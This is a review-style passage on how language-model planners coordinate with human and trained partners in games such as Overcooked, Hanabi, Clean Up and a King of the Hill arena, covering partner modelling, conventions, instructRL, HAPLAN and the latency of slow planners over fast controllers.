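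The adaptive agent tries to identify its partner's order by running three predictors, which model partners of orders 0, 1 and 2, and checking which one best predicts the real partner. Mu and colleagues compared two rules for using the results. "Follow the leader" always uses the predictor with the fewest mistakes. "Hedge" starts with equal weights, multiplies a predictor's weight by about 0.37 each time it is wrong, and picks a predictor at random in proportion to the weights. If only the order-0 predictor is right in the first round, its chance of being picked rises from 33 to 58 per cent.

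The language model was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and a routine converted its chosen actions into moves. The players shared a reward in every game. The results below are averages over 30 runs. In the version of the A-or-B game shown here, agents remember only the previous round. In Overcooked, lower numbers are better, and the limit is 100 steps.

| Pair of agents | A-or-B game: points out of 75 | Overcooked: steps to finish |
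|---|---|---|
| Order 0 and order 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Order 1 and order 1 | 0 | 96 |
| Order 2 and order 2 | 0 | 84 |
| Order 0 and order 1 | 75 | 44 |
| Order 1 and order 2 | 75 | 49 |
| Two adaptive agents, follow the leader | 0 | 51 |
| Two adaptive agents, Hedge | 68 | 51 |

Two agents that both use follow-the-leader adapt to each other at the same time and never get out of their mismatch. Hedge chooses at random, so one agent can change while the other stays the same. With partners whose theory-of-mind order was fixed, both versions did nearly as well as an agent with the ideal order.

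Mu and colleagues also paired the adaptive agent with a cook trained by reinforcement learning. The adaptive agent mostly classified this cook as order 0, meaning that the cook's moves gave little sign that it was predicting its partner. Across games with different kinds of partner, the adaptive agent finished in an average of 48 or 49 steps and the trained cook in 49, so the extra reasoning brought no clear gain over training.

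Researchers often test language agents in teams of identical copies, which fail here because they reason to the same depth. In *Clean Up*, two such planners might both go to the river, each conclude that the other will clean it, and both return to the orchard. An observer, or a planner with a partner model, could easily mistake this for free-riding and punish it. The problem should be milder in games with more ways to succeed. With three options instead of two, and more randomness in the model's replies, two order-0 agents averaged 40.5 points instead of 0.

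### Acting on what the planner has inferred

A correct belief about a partner is useless if the agent keeps following its old plan. This can happen in a two-level agent because the planner usually waits for the current subgoal to end before choosing another.

Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, measured this problem in a burrito-making version of Overcooked with a shared reward. They took the decisions at which an agent had correctly identified its partner's current task, and calculated the share at which it still started or continued something that duplicated the partner's work or didn't fit with it. This "belief-action gap" was 41 per cent for ProAgent in an open kitchen.

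Their own agent has GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 as its planner and uses ordinary probability instead of a language model to track the partner. For each skill *g* that the partner might be carrying out, it multiplies a starting belief b₀(g) by the probability of the partner's recent moves under that skill:

b(g) ∝ b₀(g) × ∏ π(a | o, g).

The starting belief is based on how often the partner has completed each skill earlier in the game. The probabilities π(a | o, g) come from the agent's own controller, on the assumption that the partner would move roughly as the agent would with the same task.

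Suppose the agent is 80 per cent sure that its partner is washing plates, with chopping as the only alternative. The partner then makes three moves, each with a probability of 0.3 if it is washing and 0.7 if it is chopping. If the partner is washing, the probability of all three moves is only 0.3³, or 0.027, which is below the agent's threshold of 0.04. The agent treats this as a contradiction, interrupts what it is doing and asks the planner for a new skill. Its belief that the partner is washing falls to 24 per cent. To prevent needless interruptions, the agent interrupts itself only if the old belief was stable and at least 65 per cent confident, and then waits six steps before it can do so again.

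Both agents identified the partner's task correctly 78 or 79 per cent of the time in the open kitchen, but the new one cut the gap from 41 to 20 per cent there and from 38 to 28 per cent in a ring-shaped kitchen. With partners that preferred plating and washing, the new agent interrupted its plan about twice per game in the open kitchen and earned 1,533 points. An agent that replanned every ten steps earned 1,490 points with 43 interruptions, and one that used a language model to decide when to replan earned 1,480 with 119.

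Goel and colleagues also tested the system with parts switched off. In that same setting, an agent that used its beliefs only to decide when to interrupt earned 1,405 points, one that only wrote them into the planner's prompt earned 1,190, and one that did neither earned 1,080. The timing of the new decision seems to have mattered more than telling the planner what the partner was doing. However, with one group of partners in the ring kitchen, the agent with neither feature did best.

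The comparison also retested Hypothetical Minds and ProAgent, and included two agents trained by reinforcement learning with varied simulated partners, GAMMA and TALENTS. Each figure covers four partners and five seeds, and the scores varied widely from game to game:

| Kitchen and partners' preference | Bayesian agent (GPT-4o) | ProAgent | Hypothetical Minds | GAMMA | TALENTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
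| Open, plating and washing | 1,533 | 732 | 608 | 1,189 | 1,212 |
| Open, chopping and potting | 337 | 388 | 369 | 360 | 398 |
| Open, fetching ingredients | 1,420 | 549 | 480 | 692 | 1,101 |
| Ring, plating and washing | 663 | 313 | 388 | 1,124 | 1,019 |
| Ring, chopping and potting | 231 | 161 | 188 | 649 | 935 |
| Ring, fetching ingredients | 506 | 271 | 275 | 864 | 1,237 |

Hypothetical Minds did not consistently outscore ProAgent here, so its success in the Melting Pot kitchen did not carry over. In *Forced Coordination*, which the table leaves out, all the language agents scored below 50. Counting that kitchen and both versions of the Bayesian agent, a trained agent outscored every language agent in seven of nine settings, though in one of them by only three points. Switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 made no consistent difference.

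The trained agents chose from the same 27 skills as the language agents, so they probably did not lead because they walked faster. Goel and colleagues attribute the gap to the language model's choice of skills. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, the weakness seemed to lie in collecting tokens. A language planner can therefore lose to a trained agent by choosing the wrong skills or by carrying them out poorly, and a better controller can fix only the second problem. It is unclear whether the shared controller in this study was trained.

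Their method suggests that a trained controller could also infer other players' subgoals. The controller already gives the probability of every move under every subgoal, which the belief formula requires. In *Clean Up*, the network that moves the agent to the river could also estimate whether another player is heading there to clean or passing by on the way to an apple. A path-finding script would need extra assumptions to do this, because it picks one move and gives the rest no probability.

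In a kitchen with a shared reward, a partner has no reason to mislead anyone, so the agent can treat its moves as evidence of its plans. In a mixed-motive game, a player might walk towards the river to make others expect it to clean, without intending to. Melting Pot has a simple case of such deception in Running With Scissors, where one opponent tries to see what the agent is collecting and counter it. The recommended reply is to pretend to collect one token and then switch. Cross and colleagues did not design their agent to bluff, and it won that scenario mainly because the opponent was bad at scouting.

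## Setting conventions that people and trained agents can follow

An agent has less to infer about its partners if all players start with the same expectations. A convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, like driving on the right, and it works because everyone expects it. Agents also develop conventions in self-play, but partners who haven't trained with them can't guess what those conventions are. A language model is trained on a lot of text about how people share out work, so it might propose a convention that people would recognise. It might also pass on one that a person has chosen.

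### Why self-play leads to arbitrary conventions

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each pull a lever. Nine levers look the same, and both players get 1 if they pull the same one. In self-play, two agents that happen to match on some lever soon learn to pull it every time. A pair trained separately will probably settle on a different lever. Both pairs score perfectly, but agents from separate runs match only one time in nine. Robots that learn to swerve left or right when they meet have the same problem, and those from separate runs crash half the time.

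Go programs don't need to learn their opponents' conventions because one player's gain is the other's loss. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018) explains that in two-player games of this kind, every equilibrium strategy guarantees a player the best result it can secure against any opponent. Driving has two good equilibria, everyone on the left or everyone on the right, and a driver following one will crash into a driver following the other. Cars trained in simulation might avoid one another perfectly and still drive on the wrong side of the road for the country where they are used.

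One remedy is to train agents to avoid arbitrary choices. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, did this by using a game's known symmetries, meaning the parts that could be swapped without changing the game. Suppose the lever game had a tenth lever with a reward of 0.9. Two strangers choosing among the nine identical levers would average 0.11, so both should pull the tenth. In the card game Hanabi, agents trained this way scored higher with partners from separate training runs than ordinary self-play agents did.

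Avoiding arbitrary choices helps less without the tenth lever. People would then look for a label, and if one of the nine levers were painted red, many would pull it. A language model can use labels too, but its partner has to interpret them the same way.

### What language models consider natural

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues tested this in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (November 2026), using very small games in which the players share a reward. In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light without losing any reward, or give up 5 to remove the wall so that Bob can see the animal. She can also end the game for a reward of 1, and Bob can decline to guess for 0.5.

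Removing the wall guarantees 5. If Bob always guesses, and reads the light as Alice intended with probability *q*, signalling yields 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) on average, which exceeds 5 only when *q* is above 0.75. Strangers with no shared convention have a *q* of about 0.5, so signalling yields about 0 on average and Alice should remove the wall.

Most of the frontier models signalled anyway. Gemini 3 Pro used "light on" to mean cat, after reasoning that neither meaning was inherently better. GPT-5.2 used it to mean dog and described this as the natural convention. Models that wrote whole programs for the game often put "cat" before "dog" alphabetically and "on" before "off", so "on" meant cat. Others treated the light as a binary digit, so "off" came first and meant cat. Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

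The models had no stable convention of their own. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75 per cent of the time when given no information about its partner, but only about 5 per cent of the time when told that the partner was an identical copy. Otherwise, in the identical-copy case, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the partner could not use the light to identify the animal.

Greater capability did not reliably help. Qwen3-14B found the safe solution, while the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than the older GPT-5.2. The models did much better in a game where the hints were meaningfully related to the right answer, matching human scores and using the same strategies as people. A planner is therefore more likely to guess a stranger's convention when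 the task suggests one, such as giving the onions to the cook standing next to them.

Hayler and colleagues also gave all the agents a short instruction to avoid any signal or division of roles that they could swap for an equally good one. The agents then consistently removed the wall. But the instruction made them too cautious in games where they could have built a convention by trial and error, because they kept choosing the safe option.

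### Conventions between people and models

Partners who interact repeatedly can build a convention as they go. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten ambiguous figures made of geometric shapes. One partner described a figure for the other to pick out, and they swapped roles each turn. Each figure came up five times.

Pairs of people improved from 81 to 93 per cent correct, while their descriptions shrank from 20 words to 6. Pairs of GPT-5 copies improved from 56 to 99 per cent, but still used 56 words per description at the end. Mixed pairs improved from 54 to only about 70 per cent. People tended to use comparisons, such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 listed shapes and their positions. In mixed pairs, people often proposed a short name that GPT-5 did not adopt.

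Jones and colleagues then prompted GPT-5 to use short comparisons and to shorten them over time. Messages in mixed pairs became as short as those between people, but accuracy rose only slightly and remained well below that of human pairs, so style did not fully explain the difference. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need similar ways of interpreting the figures, which two copies of a model have from the start.

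These pairs had 50 turns with feedback, whereas the models in the cat-and-dog game had no shared history. The two experiments suggest that a planner needs either time with its partner or an explicit agreement to coordinate. They also show that a model's success with copies of itself is poor evidence that it will coordinate with people.

### HAPLAN: agreeing on roles before the game

HAPLAN, a system for two-player Overcooked, uses an explicit agreement. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Human-AI Coordination via Preparatory Language-based Convention*, had ChatGPT write a plan for both cooks before each game. The person begins with a request, for example that the agent should put onions in the pots while the person delivers the soup. ChatGPT then works through the problem in separate conversations, each of which receives the results of earlier ones:

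1. It extracts the dish and each cook's duties from the request.
2. It lists the jobs for each cook and pot.
3. It adds locations, usually choosing the nearest supply of onions or plates.
4. It estimates how long each job will take.
5. It puts the jobs in order.

The result is two lists of steps such as "Fetch an onion at (2,1)" and "Deliver the onion to (1,2)". The person checks the plan and can ask for changes, which restart the process.

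Dividing the work between conversations greatly improved the plans that 2023 models produced. When the agent was asked to fill only one particular pot and deliver nothing, a single conversation never produced a correct plan. Separate conversations produced one 60 per cent of the time, and 90 per cent of the time after Guan and colleagues split the problem into smaller parts. Current models may need less help of this kind.

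A controller carries out the agent's list using two learned skills, "fetch" and "deliver". It learned each skill by imitating about 50 human demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning, and it receives the coordinates as part of its input. The other cook moved at random during the demonstrations so that the controller would learn to cope with a partner in any position.

Guan and colleagues compared HAPLAN with three reinforcement-learned agents that had practised with varied pools of simulated partners: FCP, MEP and HSP. The first test used simulated partners with fixed preferences, such as one that only delivered soup. HAPLAN had the highest score in nine of ten settings. Its largest lead over HSP, the strongest of the three overall, was 221 to 128, in a kitchen called *Soup Coordination* with a partner that preferred to load tomatoes and deliver the soup.

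In the second test, 12 volunteers with little experience of the game played three rounds with each agent in each kitchen. The published scores, averaged over the five kitchens, are:

| Agent | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAPLAN | 268 | 292 | 310 |
| HSP | 269 | 286 | 291 |
| MEP | 260 | 273 | 282 |
| FCP | 258 | 272 | 274 |

Guan and colleagues report an average improvement of 15 per cent over the state of the art with real people, but HAPLAN's lead in these scores is smaller. It had no lead over HSP in the first round, and by the third it was about 7 per cent ahead of HSP and 13 per cent ahead of FCP.

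The later gains probably came from people learning what to ask for. In *Asymmetric Advantages*, one volunteer first gave each cook a separate pot, then found that delivering was quicker for the person and loading onions was quicker for the agent. After dividing the work that way, the volunteer noticed idle time while the soup cooked and began adding a few onions before fetching a dish. Such experiments are easier when the agent predictably follows its part of the plan.

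Only HAPLAN's partners could talk to their agent, so the test can't separate the quality of ChatGPT's plans from the benefit of knowing what the other cook will do. Giving volunteers a written description of HSP's habits would have helped separate the two. HAPLAN's plan is also fixed until the next round, whereas other systems accept spoken commands during play.

### instructRL: putting the convention into training

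A language model can also influence which convention an agent learns. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (Hu and Sadigh, 2023) introduced instructRL, in which a person describes the desired convention in a sentence or two. Given this instruction and a description of the current situation, the language model assigns a probability to each available action. These probabilities form a prior that steers the training of an ordinary one-level agent. The language model does not choose goals during the game.

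One version uses Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent estimates a value Q for each action, meaning the total discounted reward it expects after taking that action. An ordinary Q-learning agent picks the action with the highest Q, apart from occasional random moves to explore. The instructRL agent picks the action with the highest value of

Q + λ log *p*,

where λ sets the strength of the prior. The extra term affects which actions the agent takes, but the game reward remains the only reward that Q counts.

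Suppose λ is 0.25, and the language model gives the action that follows the instruction a probability of 0.9 and the alternative 0.1. The extra term is 0.25 × log 0.9, or −0.03, for the first action and 0.25 × log 0.1, or −0.58, for the second. The prior thus gives the first action an advantage of about 0.55. If that action has a Q of 2, the agent chooses as follows:

| Q of the alternative | Score of the instructed action | Score of the alternative | Choice |
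|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.97 | 1.42 | Instructed action |
| 2.5 | 1.97 | 1.92 | Instructed action |
| 2.6 | 1.97 | 2.02 | Alternative |
| 4.0 | 1.97 | 3.42 | Alternative |

The prior settles a tie or a close contest, and loses as soon as the alternative is worth more than 0.55 extra.

Hu and Sadigh first tried this in Say-Select, a game with five balls, some worth 1 and the others −1. Alice can see the values and says a number. Bob, who can't see them, then takes a ball or quits. Any ball he takes goes back with a value of −1. The obvious convention is for Bob to take the ball that Alice names and quit when she repeats a number. Ordinary Q-learning finds perfect strategies too, but they can use any code, such as Bob taking ball 4 when Alice says 2.

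Bob's instruction was "I should select the same number as my partner", and the prior came from GPT-J, a small model with 6 billion parameters. With λ at 0.25, all ten training runs produced the obvious convention. The instruction did not mention quitting, and GPT-J could not determine when Bob should quit, so the agent learned this from the reward.

The harder test was Hanabi, in which two players try to play cards of each colour in ascending order. They can see each other's cards but not their own, and can give a limited number of hints about the colour or rank of each other's cards. Many experienced players use colour hints to mean "play this card" and rank hints to mean "keep this card", but the reverse works just as well. Hu and Sadigh trained one agent for each convention, which they stated as an instruction. Before training, they asked GPT-3.5 whether each action fitted the instruction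 and stored its yes-or-no answers. The trained agents followed their instructions and scored about 23.8 and 23.9 out of 25 when playing with copies of themselves, nearly the same as an ordinary Q-learning agent.

Ten people then played one game with each of three partners:

| Partner | Average score | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning agent | 9.8 | 5 of 10 |
| instructRL agent, person not told its convention | 7.8 | 6 of 10 |
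| instructRL agent, person told its convention | 18.7 | 1 of 10 |

People scored higher with the instructRL agent than with the ordinary one only when they knew its convention. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can help teach an agent a convention that a person has put into words, but it does not show that people will guess the convention unaided. It also did not test whether people would score higher with the ordinary agent if they were given a description of its habits. That agent mixed colour and rank hints, which would have been harder to describe in a sentence.

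Adding the prior after training barely helped. Hu and Sadigh added λ log *p* to the fixed Q-values of the trained Q-learning agent, then paired that agent with the agents that had trained on the instructions. At the best settings, its average score rose from 21.13 to 21.30 with the rank-hint agent and from 21.86 to 22.04 with the colour-hint agent. Its score with its own copies fell steadily as λ increased. The Q-values probably already reflected a partner who used the old convention. The same could happen in a two-level agent if its controllers learned habits such as always passing on the left and the designer later tried to change them through the planner's prompt.

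Expert human conventions can be more elaborate than "colour means play". Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, compared thousands of human plays in Hanabi with those of trained agents. For each play, they calculated the chance of failure from the literal content of the hints and the visible cards, then subtracted the actual failure rate. A large difference suggests that players read more into the hints than their literal content. The difference was 26 percentage points for people and 22 for the most convention-dependent agents. Most of the human lead came from hints about one card that pointed to a different card. For plays that followed a colour hint of this kind, the difference was 61 points for people and 14 for the agents.

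The people in this study came from an online community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so a person could give one of these conventions to instructRL as its instruction. However, Hu and Sadigh tested only much simpler instructions.

### Choosing a convention and resisting defection

In a coordination game, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, nobody gains by breaking the convention. In a social dilemma, a player can gain by breaking an agreement while the others keep it. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021) combines both problems in a version of *Clean Up* with two kinds of pollution. If the players clean both kinds equally, no apples grow, so they have to agree on which kind to clean. They also have to get enough players to do the cleaning.

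A planner could solve the first problem by announcing which kind of pollution to clean, because once the other players follow, cleaning the other kind is wasted effort. The announcement doesn't solve the second problem, because players can still free-ride.

In the textbook Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against a cooperator earns 2 more than cooperating. If the agent plays a single round, so that Q is simply the payoff, the instructRL formula with λ at 0.25 turns a prior of 0.9 for cooperation into an advantage of only 0.55, which is too small to prevent defection. The language model would have to give cooperation a probability of more than 99.96 per cent to outweigh the gain from defecting. The designer could instead keep the probability at 0.9 and raise λ above 0.91, but the prior would then also override any other difference in value of up to 2 points, including useful differences that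 the agent had learned from reward.

The training schedule also matters. In the Hanabi experiments, Hu and Sadigh started λ, the weight on the language model's prior, at 0.15 and halved it at regular intervals, to below 0.01 in the last fifth of training. The convention survived because both players had learned it by then, and leaving it would have lost them points. In a one-round dilemma, an agent scores higher by defecting, so it would return to defecting as λ shrank, whatever the language model recommended. Training the planner on game reward raises a similar problem.

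Repeated play can change this, because Q includes future rewards. If the other players reliably punish defection, cooperating may have the higher Q, and the prior then only has to help the players settle on a cooperative arrangement.

### Following a group's rules

Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) build on this possibility in *Normative Modules*. They argue that punishment by other group members can turn a cooperation problem into a coordination problem, because the members then have to agree on what to punish. In the five-player game from the first section, a player whose four partners all cooperate earns 6 by cooperating and 8 by defecting. Suppose each partner can take 0.6 from a defector. If all four do so, defecting earns 5.6, which is less than cooperating earns. If only three do, defecting earns 6.2, which is more. Punishment works here only if everyone punishes the same behaviour,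 and an institution such as a court or a chief can tell them which behaviour to punish.

A newcomer has to find out which institution the group obeys. Sarkar and colleagues put a GPT-4 agent into a simulated farming village where it could pick any of five fruits. One or more chieftains announced which fruit to harvest. The other villagers followed fixed rules and criticized anyone who picked the wrong one. Before acting, the agent predicted whether the community and each chieftain would criticize each option. It gave more weight to chieftains whose verdicts matched the community's.

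When the village had a single chieftain whom nobody obeyed, the agent with the extra module learned to ignore the chieftain's announcements if there were five other villagers, but tended to follow them if there was only one other villager. An agent without the module often kept obeying the chieftain even while the others criticized it. When there were several chieftains and the group followed one of them, the agent with the module picked the right fruit at least 90 per cent of the time. Each setting had only three trials.

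The theory concerns mixed-motive games, but in the experiment the agent's interests did not conflict with the group's. The agent's prompt included the information that the village did better if everyone picked the same fruit and an instruction to "be a good citizen", but no fruit gave the agent a higher reward than another. The other villagers' criticism was verbal and automatic. The results therefore show that a language model can learn which rule a group follows. A test of whether it can resist defecting would need a forbidden fruit that gave the agent a higher reward, and villagers who had to give up something to punish.

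An agent that always adopts its partner's convention can also get stuck with a poor one. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, October 2026) trained agents with some partners that knew a single convention and others that could switch between several. The agents had no language model, and the players shared a reward. In a game of matching actions, the trained agent tried for three to six steps to move an inflexible partner to a better convention before giving in, while most of the other agents tested gave in within three. When some conventions gave higher rewards than others, this persistence reduced the reward by up to 5 per cent with inflexible partners but increased it by 10 to 50 per cent with flexible ones.

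Players who share a reward agree on which convention is best. But in *Clean Up*, an agent rewarded only for its own apples would prefer that its partner do all the cleaning. The same training could teach it to steer a flexible partner into that role.

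## Running a slow planner above a fast controller

A planner can model its partners and their convention correctly and still fail because its decisions arrive too late. Suppose a game runs at three moves a second, about the pace of Overcooked with a human partner. If the planner takes two seconds to reply, its reply is based on a state that is six moves old. If it starts each decision as soon as it finishes the last, the information behind each subgoal is six moves old when the subgoal begins and twelve moves old when the next one replaces it.

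The harm from this delay depends on the subgoal. "Clean the river" will probably still make sense six moves later, and the controller can steer around anything that has moved. "Pick two of the three apples in that patch" is riskier. If another player takes one apple during the delay, the agent picks the last two and the patch never grows back. The agent would look greedy to an observer, even though the subgoal was meant to leave one apple.

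Most tests pause the game while the model thinks, so they don't show the effect of its delay. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) built three games that keep running, including Overcooked with a scripted partner. They measured time in tokens, the words or parts of words that a model writes. An agent that reasoned at length before acting averaged a score of 0.92 out of 1 when it could write 32,000 tokens per game step, but only 0.05 when limited to 4,000.

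Better models have not removed the problem. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.1-sol with Jev, a model that picks from a list of options. Jev took about half a second per reply. GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds, which would be 57 moves at three moves a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six single-player games when they paused for each reply. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.51 out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51.

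Slow replies also mean fewer actions. In a two-player task in *OmniGameArena* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 0.368 under one test protocol and 0.048 under another that left it time for only 14 actions instead of 84. Its score per action fell much less. A controller can prevent most of this loss by acting while the planner generates its reply, but the planner's information will still be just as out of date.

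### When to ask for a new subgoal

The simplest rule is to ask the planner for instructions at fixed intervals. Tang, Allen and colleagues (2026) tested this rule in *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents*, using a vision-language model as the planner and a trained controller in single-player Minecraft. With GPT-4o as the planner, the agent scored 9.60 when it received an instruction every 16 steps. It scored 10.75 when the planner gave instructions only if it was unsure enough about how things were going, with at least 32 steps between instructions. Two other planners showed the same pattern. The second rule also gave the controller more time to carry out each instruction, so the gain may not come from choosing the right moment.

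Another rule is to call the planner when the current subgoal ends. The agent then needs a way to tell that the subgoal is finished, and Tang and colleagues trained their controller to output the probability of this at every step. The agent also needs something to do while it waits for the planner. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) states that, for an agent working through a queue of actions, the actions left when it sends a request must last at least as long as the reply takes. In the example above, the agent would have to request the next subgoal at least six moves before the current one ends. A longer queue allows for slower replies, but it also delays the first action that can take account of new information. *AgenticCache* (2026) points out that a plan made while the previous one is still running may already be invalid when it starts.

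Tang and colleagues shorten the wait for each new instruction by having the planner draft it while the controller works on the current one. In their Overcooked test, the planner took 1.1 seconds on average to reply, and 165 game steps passed between the end of one instruction and the arrival of the next. The simulation was running at about 170 steps a second. At three moves a second, the same delay would last about three moves, so a delay given in steps is hard to interpret without knowing the speed of the game.

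Waiting for a subgoal to end is risky when the situation can change before then. The Bayesian agent of Goel and colleagues therefore interrupts its current subgoal when its partner does something unexpected. *Towards Real-time Adaptation of Embodied Agent in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Zhang and Huang, 2024) takes a similar approach with MonTA, an Overcooked agent that checks for problems seven times a second and calls a large model only when it finds one.

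MonTA's monitor turns a text description of the kitchen into a list of numbers and compares it with stored examples that GPT-4o had labelled as needing a change of plan or not. The monitor took 0.15 seconds and was right 92 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o took 0.42 seconds to make the same judgement and was right 80 per cent of the time. If both cooks are about to do the same job, GPT-4o proposes a different one, which took 2.1 seconds and worked in 68 per cent of the test scenes. If they are about to block each other, it proposes a detour, which took 0.8 seconds and worked in 43 per cent. A path-finding script carries out the new plan. At three moves a second, MonTA can detect a clash within one move but may need six more to find a solution.

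MonTA played in three kitchens with a scripted partner that never gave way. It averaged 156 points in an open kitchen and 53 and 77 in two narrow ones, where an agent with only scripted rules scored zero. It also beat an agent that called a language model at the end of each subgoal. This suggests that it is better to replan when something unexpected happens than after each subgoal, but the other agent also couldn't plan detours, so timing may not explain the whole difference. The results come from only five games per kitchen.

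The players shared a reward, and the monitor checked only for clashing jobs and blocked paths. A teammate who stops cleaning in *Clean Up* causes neither, so the designer would have to give the monitor examples of free-riding for it to detect this.

### A small fast model under a large slow one

The planner itself can also have two speeds. The Hierarchical Language Agent (HLA), which first appeared in 2023, is the best-known early example. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination*, built it for a harder version of Overcooked with chopping, burning pots and orders that expire. A person and the agent share the score and can talk during the game. The agent has three parts:

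- The Slow Mind, GPT-3.5, works out what the person's messages mean, replies to them and checks whether the agent has done what the person asked.
- The Fast Mind, a compressed version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, picks the next of 21 subgoals, such as "Chop Lettuce".
- The Executor, a script, finds a path and makes the moves. If a subgoal becomes impossible halfway through, it reports a failure and the Fast Mind chooses again.

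When the person says "one more", the Fast Mind acts on those words at once, then switches to the Slow Mind's interpretation when it arrives. In games with people, the immediate choice matched the later one 84 to 88 per cent of the time. The Fast Mind also used hand-written values that favoured urgent jobs, such as serving a soup before its order expired.

HLA took 1.07 seconds on average to choose a subgoal after a command. A version without the Slow Mind took 2.30 seconds, because its small model also had to write the chat messages, and a version without the Fast Mind took 4.16 seconds. At the game's usual 2.5 moves a second, HLA's delay lasts about three moves, and the delay without the Fast Mind lasts about ten.

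Liu and colleagues report a delay of 0.08 seconds per move, compared with 0.28 for the next fastest agent. They calculated this figure by dividing the delay for choosing a subgoal by the number of moves in that subgoal. The person still waits about a second for the first move, and the rest follow quickly.

Sixty volunteers then played with all three agents, 15 on each of four maps:

| Map | HLA | Without the Slow Mind | Without the Fast Mind |
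|---|---|---|---|
| *Ring* | 114 | 93 | 81 |
| *Bottleneck* | 130 | 104 | 102 |
| *Partition* | 100 | 58 | 33 |
| *Quick* | 117 | 71 | 61 |

Averaged over the maps, HLA scored 42 per cent more than the version without the Slow Mind and 67 per cent more than the one without the Fast Mind. Liu and colleagues summarise these gains as about 50 per cent. The gains were largest on *Partition*, where neither player can finish an order alone, and on *Quick*, where the game runs faster. Only 27 per cent of the "serve" subgoals that the slowest agent carried out were useful, compared with all of HLA's. The rest were either wrong from the start or out of date by the time the agent acted.

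The study used a scripted controller and a shared score, so it provides evidence about speed and communication but not about trained control or social dilemmas. It does show that the small model needed some kind of controller. When the model had to choose single moves, it got stuck beside a counter and finished with the lowest possible score. Liu and colleagues suggest replacing the script with a controller trained by reinforcement learning.

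The models in HLA are long out of date, but the design is still in use. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a teammate in the shooting game PUBG that uses a language model for high-level choices and a faster layer for movement and combat. Wen and colleagues run two language models side by side and feed the slow one's unfinished reasoning to the fast one. In Overcooked, this agent scored 0.89, against 0.57 for the fast model alone and zero for the slow one. However, each step lasted six minutes, so the result supports the division of labour but does not show that the agent could keep up with a person.

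Pan and colleagues use the slow model, GPT-6.1-sol, only between games, to analyze Jev's failures and write instructions for Jev. This raised Jev's average from 13.5 to 24.2. A designer could use the same method to give a fast planner better rules for sharing work, provided that the slow model also looks for failures other than low scores.

### King of the Hill: a language planner above four trained skills

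In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (June 2026), Hösch, Sestini and colleagues at the games company Electronic Arts studied a language planner with trained controllers in a fast game. They built an arena in which two teams of two fight over a circular zone. A team wins by holding the zone for a total of 8 seconds. When a player dies, their team loses half of its progress and the player returns to the game. If neither team wins within 60 seconds, the game is a draw.

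The planner, Gemma 3 27B, chooses a skill for both members of its team about twice a second. Each skill is a separate trained controller that acts 12.5 times a second, so it makes about six moves between decisions. The four skills had different training rewards:

- "Navigate" earned reward for getting closer to the zone and none for fighting.
- "Combat" earned reward for facing, hitting and killing enemies.
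- "Secure" earned reward for standing in the zone as well as for fighting.
- "Retreat" earned reward mainly for reaching a health pickup.

Hösch and colleagues used PPO to train each skill for 10 million steps in its own practice scene, against simple scripted opponents. The skills receive 20 numbers describing what is around the player. The planner receives a summary of the whole team's situation in broad categories, such as "health: MEDIUM" for anything between a third and two thirds. The researchers prompt it to reply with two numbers and no reasoning, which keeps the replies short.

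The planner's team had two opponents. One was a behaviour tree, a set of hand-written rules that the agent checks in order of priority: retreat if badly hurt, hold the zone if near it, fight any visible enemy, otherwise head for the zone. The other was a single PPO policy that had learned the whole game in 30 million steps. Each pair of teams played 1,000 games:

| Match | First team won | Second team won | Drawn |
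|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour tree v. language planner | 51.5% | 46.4% | 2.1% |
| Behaviour tree v. single policy | 72.2% | 16.8% | 11.0% |
| Language planner v. single policy | 67.0% | 19.2% | 13.8% |

The language planner clearly beat the single policy, even though the policy had about two kills for every death, compared with 0.9 for the planner's team and 0.4 for the tree's. People who played against the policy noticed that it shot from a distance instead of taking the zone. It also lacked the planner's view of the whole team, so this result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the language model.

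Hösch and colleagues call the planner's performance "statistically equivalent" to the tree's because the gap between 51.5 and 46.4 per cent gave a p-value of 0.103. Two equally good teams would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. Failing to find a difference is weaker than finding that the teams are equally good. Hösch and colleagues did not run an equivalence test, which would require specifying the largest gap that counts as negligible and then showing that the true gap is smaller.

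A rough calculation from the published win rates gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −1 to 11 percentage points for the tree's lead. An equivalence test at the usual 5 per cent level would succeed only if a lead of just over 10 points counted as negligible. If the tree's true lead were 5 points, a test on 1,000 games would fail to detect it about six times in ten.

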